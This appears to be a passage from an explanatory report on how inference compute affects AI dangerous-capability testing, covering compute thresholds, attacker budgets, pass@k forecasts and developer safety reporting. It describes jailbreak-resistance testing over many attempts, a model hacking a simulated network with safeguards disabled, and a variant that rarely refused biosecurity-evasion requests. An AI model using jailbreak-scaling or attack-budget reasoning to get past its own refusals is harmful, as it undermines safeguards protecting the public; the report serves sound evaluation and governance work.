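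### What a logarithmic axis hides

Capability curves usually have a logarithmic compute axis, which can make weak returns look strong. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a straight line on such a chart means compute must grow exponentially to produce equal gains in score. On the example sheet, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added 19 points, or about one point per half million tokens. Raising it from 10 million to 30 million added 8 points, or one per 2.5 million.

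Exponential growth in compute is typical of repeated attempts at a task. Ord notes that OpenAI's launch chart for its first reasoning model, o1, looked much like Brown and colleagues' charts of repeated attempts. He guessed that o1 was doing better than repeated attempts would, but the chart alone couldn't show this.

Ord's main example is o3, the model that followed o1, on the puzzle test ARC-AGI. OpenAI's best result cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. The high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the two models had no tested budgets in common. The chart therefore couldn't show how much better o3 was at the same cost. He suggests plotting models over overlapping budgets, together with human performance and repeated attempts by a simple method. A steeper line or a higher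 plateau would then be evidence of progress.

Ord was mostly warning against overestimating progress, but in a safety test, a high cost is reassuring only if nobody who wants the result would pay it. A criminal might spend $3,000 to get into a bank's network, even though a company won't spend that much on a $3 puzzle.

### The case for testing at higher budgets

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety. He proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute, and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

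His argument also applies to models that have already passed their safety tests. A developer can sell a version that thinks for longer or runs several copies at once, without training a new model. If the safety framework requires new tests only when the model changes, nobody may test this version at the compute it uses. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

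Tommaso Cerruti similarly argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model may seem safe in a limited test but become unsafe when attackers write many versions of a prompt or use other models to improve their attacks. Attackers will do this whenever the likely gain is worth the cost. Testers should therefore estimate what the model would do at budgets attackers could afford, even if those budgets exceed their own.

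AISI's own practice is close to what it recommends. In March 2026, it reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical cybersecurity tests allow. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports reach and reliability at each budget so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or too small a budget.

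Extrapolation is risky because results from low-compute runs often fit several forecasts equally well. A forecast can also give a precise-looking number for a budget far beyond any the testers tried. The example sheet extrapolates over a 3.3-fold increase in tokens, after a backtest over a threefold increase. A forecast for 10 billion tokens from the same data would be little more than a guess, and the report should leave it out or label it as a guess.

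### How much inference can replace training

Some laws identify potentially dangerous models by the amount of compute used to train them. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that inference compute could undermine this approach. He gave a rule of thumb:

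effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷. It would be well below both thresholds but as capable as models above them. Lawmakers could count inference compute too, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how each person used it.

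*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more reassuring. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so it matters a great deal whether more inference compute can make up for that limit on training.

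Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. One order of magnitude more inference compute therefore replaces about 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. The two disagree about how far this exchange can continue. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If both patterns hold, 10,000 times as much inference compute would produce less than the full gain that Ord's rule implies. Ord also noted that many methods reached plateaus, but he expected developers to keep moving those plateaus to higher levels of inference compute.

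The figure of 1.4 looks too high. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The comparison also counts tokens rather than operations. If the less-trained model has about a third as many parameters, each token takes about a third of the computation, so 14 times as many tokens use only 4.5 times as much compute. Replacing training with inference may therefore take less compute than the analysis suggests, at least until the curve flattens.

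The exchange rate also varies by task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model's advantage is greatest on hard tasks, which often matter most for safety.

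Inference compute can also weaken training-compute thresholds indirectly. A developer can have a model use a lot of inference compute to produce good answers, then train a new model on them. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence for a repeated cycle like this, but considers the concern harder to dismiss because inference is getting so cheap. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine, but it can't replace a capability curve for each one.

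### Choosing a budget from who might pay

A test budget should reflect how much people who might misuse the model could spend on one goal. The table gives invented examples for someone who can buy attempts at $10 each, recognise a success, and keep trying without getting caught.

| User | Budget for one goal | Attempts | Success rate per attempt that gives a 50% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
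| Individual | $100 | 10 | 6.7% |
| Criminal group | $50,000 | 5,000 | 0.014% |
| State | $10 million | 1 million | 0.00007% |

A tester who makes ten attempts can learn something about what an individual user could do with the model, but very little about what users with larger budgets could do. For those users, the tester needs to forecast pass@k, and should also consider that they might spend their budgets on a few much longer runs instead of many attempts.

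For this purpose, METR cites the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $100 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $5,000 on average. Ten test runs would cost $1,000, and there is an 82% chance that all ten would fail, so a tester could easily miss an ability that a small criminal group could afford to use.

Some abilities already cost so little to use that cost alone would stop very few people. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the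 model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a user of the public model could do the same to a real company.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. A higher budget could hardly improve the score, so it would be more informative to test lower budgets and find the smallest one with which an attacker could still get in.

Any budget also goes out of date as prices fall. Estimates of how fast they fall vary greatly, and the table shows what each estimate would mean for a result that costs $10,000 today.

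| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time until the result costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2025 | 4 times | 5.0 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest case | 9 times | 3.1 years |
| Ruiloba Portilla, leaving out one outlying group | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73 times | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI, fastest case | 900 times | 1.0 year |

Most of the fall in price comes from newer models that reach the same score more cheaply, so the tested model's own price may not drop this fast. The fall still gives a rough idea of when an individual will be able to afford an ability that only a state can afford today. Open models can bring that date forward, because their users can remove safeguards and spending limits. AISI found that recent open models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A developer could add a review date to the report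 sheet and repeat the assessment when prices or open models have changed enough to matter.

### What developers report

Developers were already reporting results from repeated attempts in 2025, but not consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared their published tests. Anthropic reported pass@30 on cybersecurity exercises and pass@5 on some virology tasks. OpenAI reported pass@12 on cybersecurity exercises and often pass@1 on tests of AI self-improvement. The comparison mentions no parallel attempts for Google DeepMind or Meta, and lists no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek. Readers could not fairly compare Anthropic's pass@30 with OpenAI's pass@12 without scores at the same number of attempts.

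By 2026, more of the published evidence covered a range of budgets. In its preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves across levels of reasoning effort. This is a clear improvement, but "high effort" is a product setting that may correspond to a different amount of compute in the next model. Results at the highest setting also don't show what the model could achieve with many attempts or a much longer run. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report for its Muse Spark model among the evidence that extra inference compute helps with cybersecurity tasks.

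OpenAI also varied the budget when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a budget of n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is pass^k with each safe response counted as a success. Reporting only a refusal rate of 99.9% would obscure the effect of the budget. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of working, the model would withstand 100 attempts 90% of the time but 1,000 attempts only 37% of the time.

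OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the policy treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. The framework combines cheap automated tests with less frequent, more thorough ones. This approach is sensible, but decision-makers can't tell from a lower bound alone how much higher the true figure might be. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

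Legal thresholds and capability tests are now both in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to judge specific capability levels from others labeled informational. Other developers could usefully do the same, so that readers can see which scores could have changed the decision.

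### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that could solve half of the tasks on the example sheet at a cost of up to $50 per attempt. Model X cost about $0.44 per million tokens, so $50 would buy a little over 100 million. It scored 49%, just below the threshold, but with a budget of only 30 million tokens. At 100 million, the forecast is 55% to 58%, and the full interval runs from 46% to 67%.

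The developer could add the safeguards straight away or pay for better evidence. Continuing a random 40 of the 165 unfinished attempts to 100 million tokens would cost at most about $1,200 and would give the score on these tasks at that budget to within about 5 percentage points. If it were still unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold, the safer choice would be to assume that it had, because a missing safeguard could allow serious harm, which is worse than inconveniencing some users with an unnecessary one.

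Testers may not have time for such runs. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release. SecureBio, an outside tester, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 to assess its biological risks and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

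The model's safeguards also changed during the assessment. An early variant, with some external safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading the screening of orders for dangerous biological material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio received launch-candidate versions only on November 6, a week before its final report. Testers could reserve long runs for measuring the underlying model's abilities, which safeguards may hide but don't remove. They could then repeat the safeguard tests, which take less compute, on the version that users will get.

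Capability tests can affect decisions well before a public release. While GPT-6 Astra was still in internal use, OpenAI concluded that the model might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all use involving tools, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. Developers need an early forecast as well as a final report, because their own staff may already be using a model by the time it is finished and ready for a full set of expensive runs.
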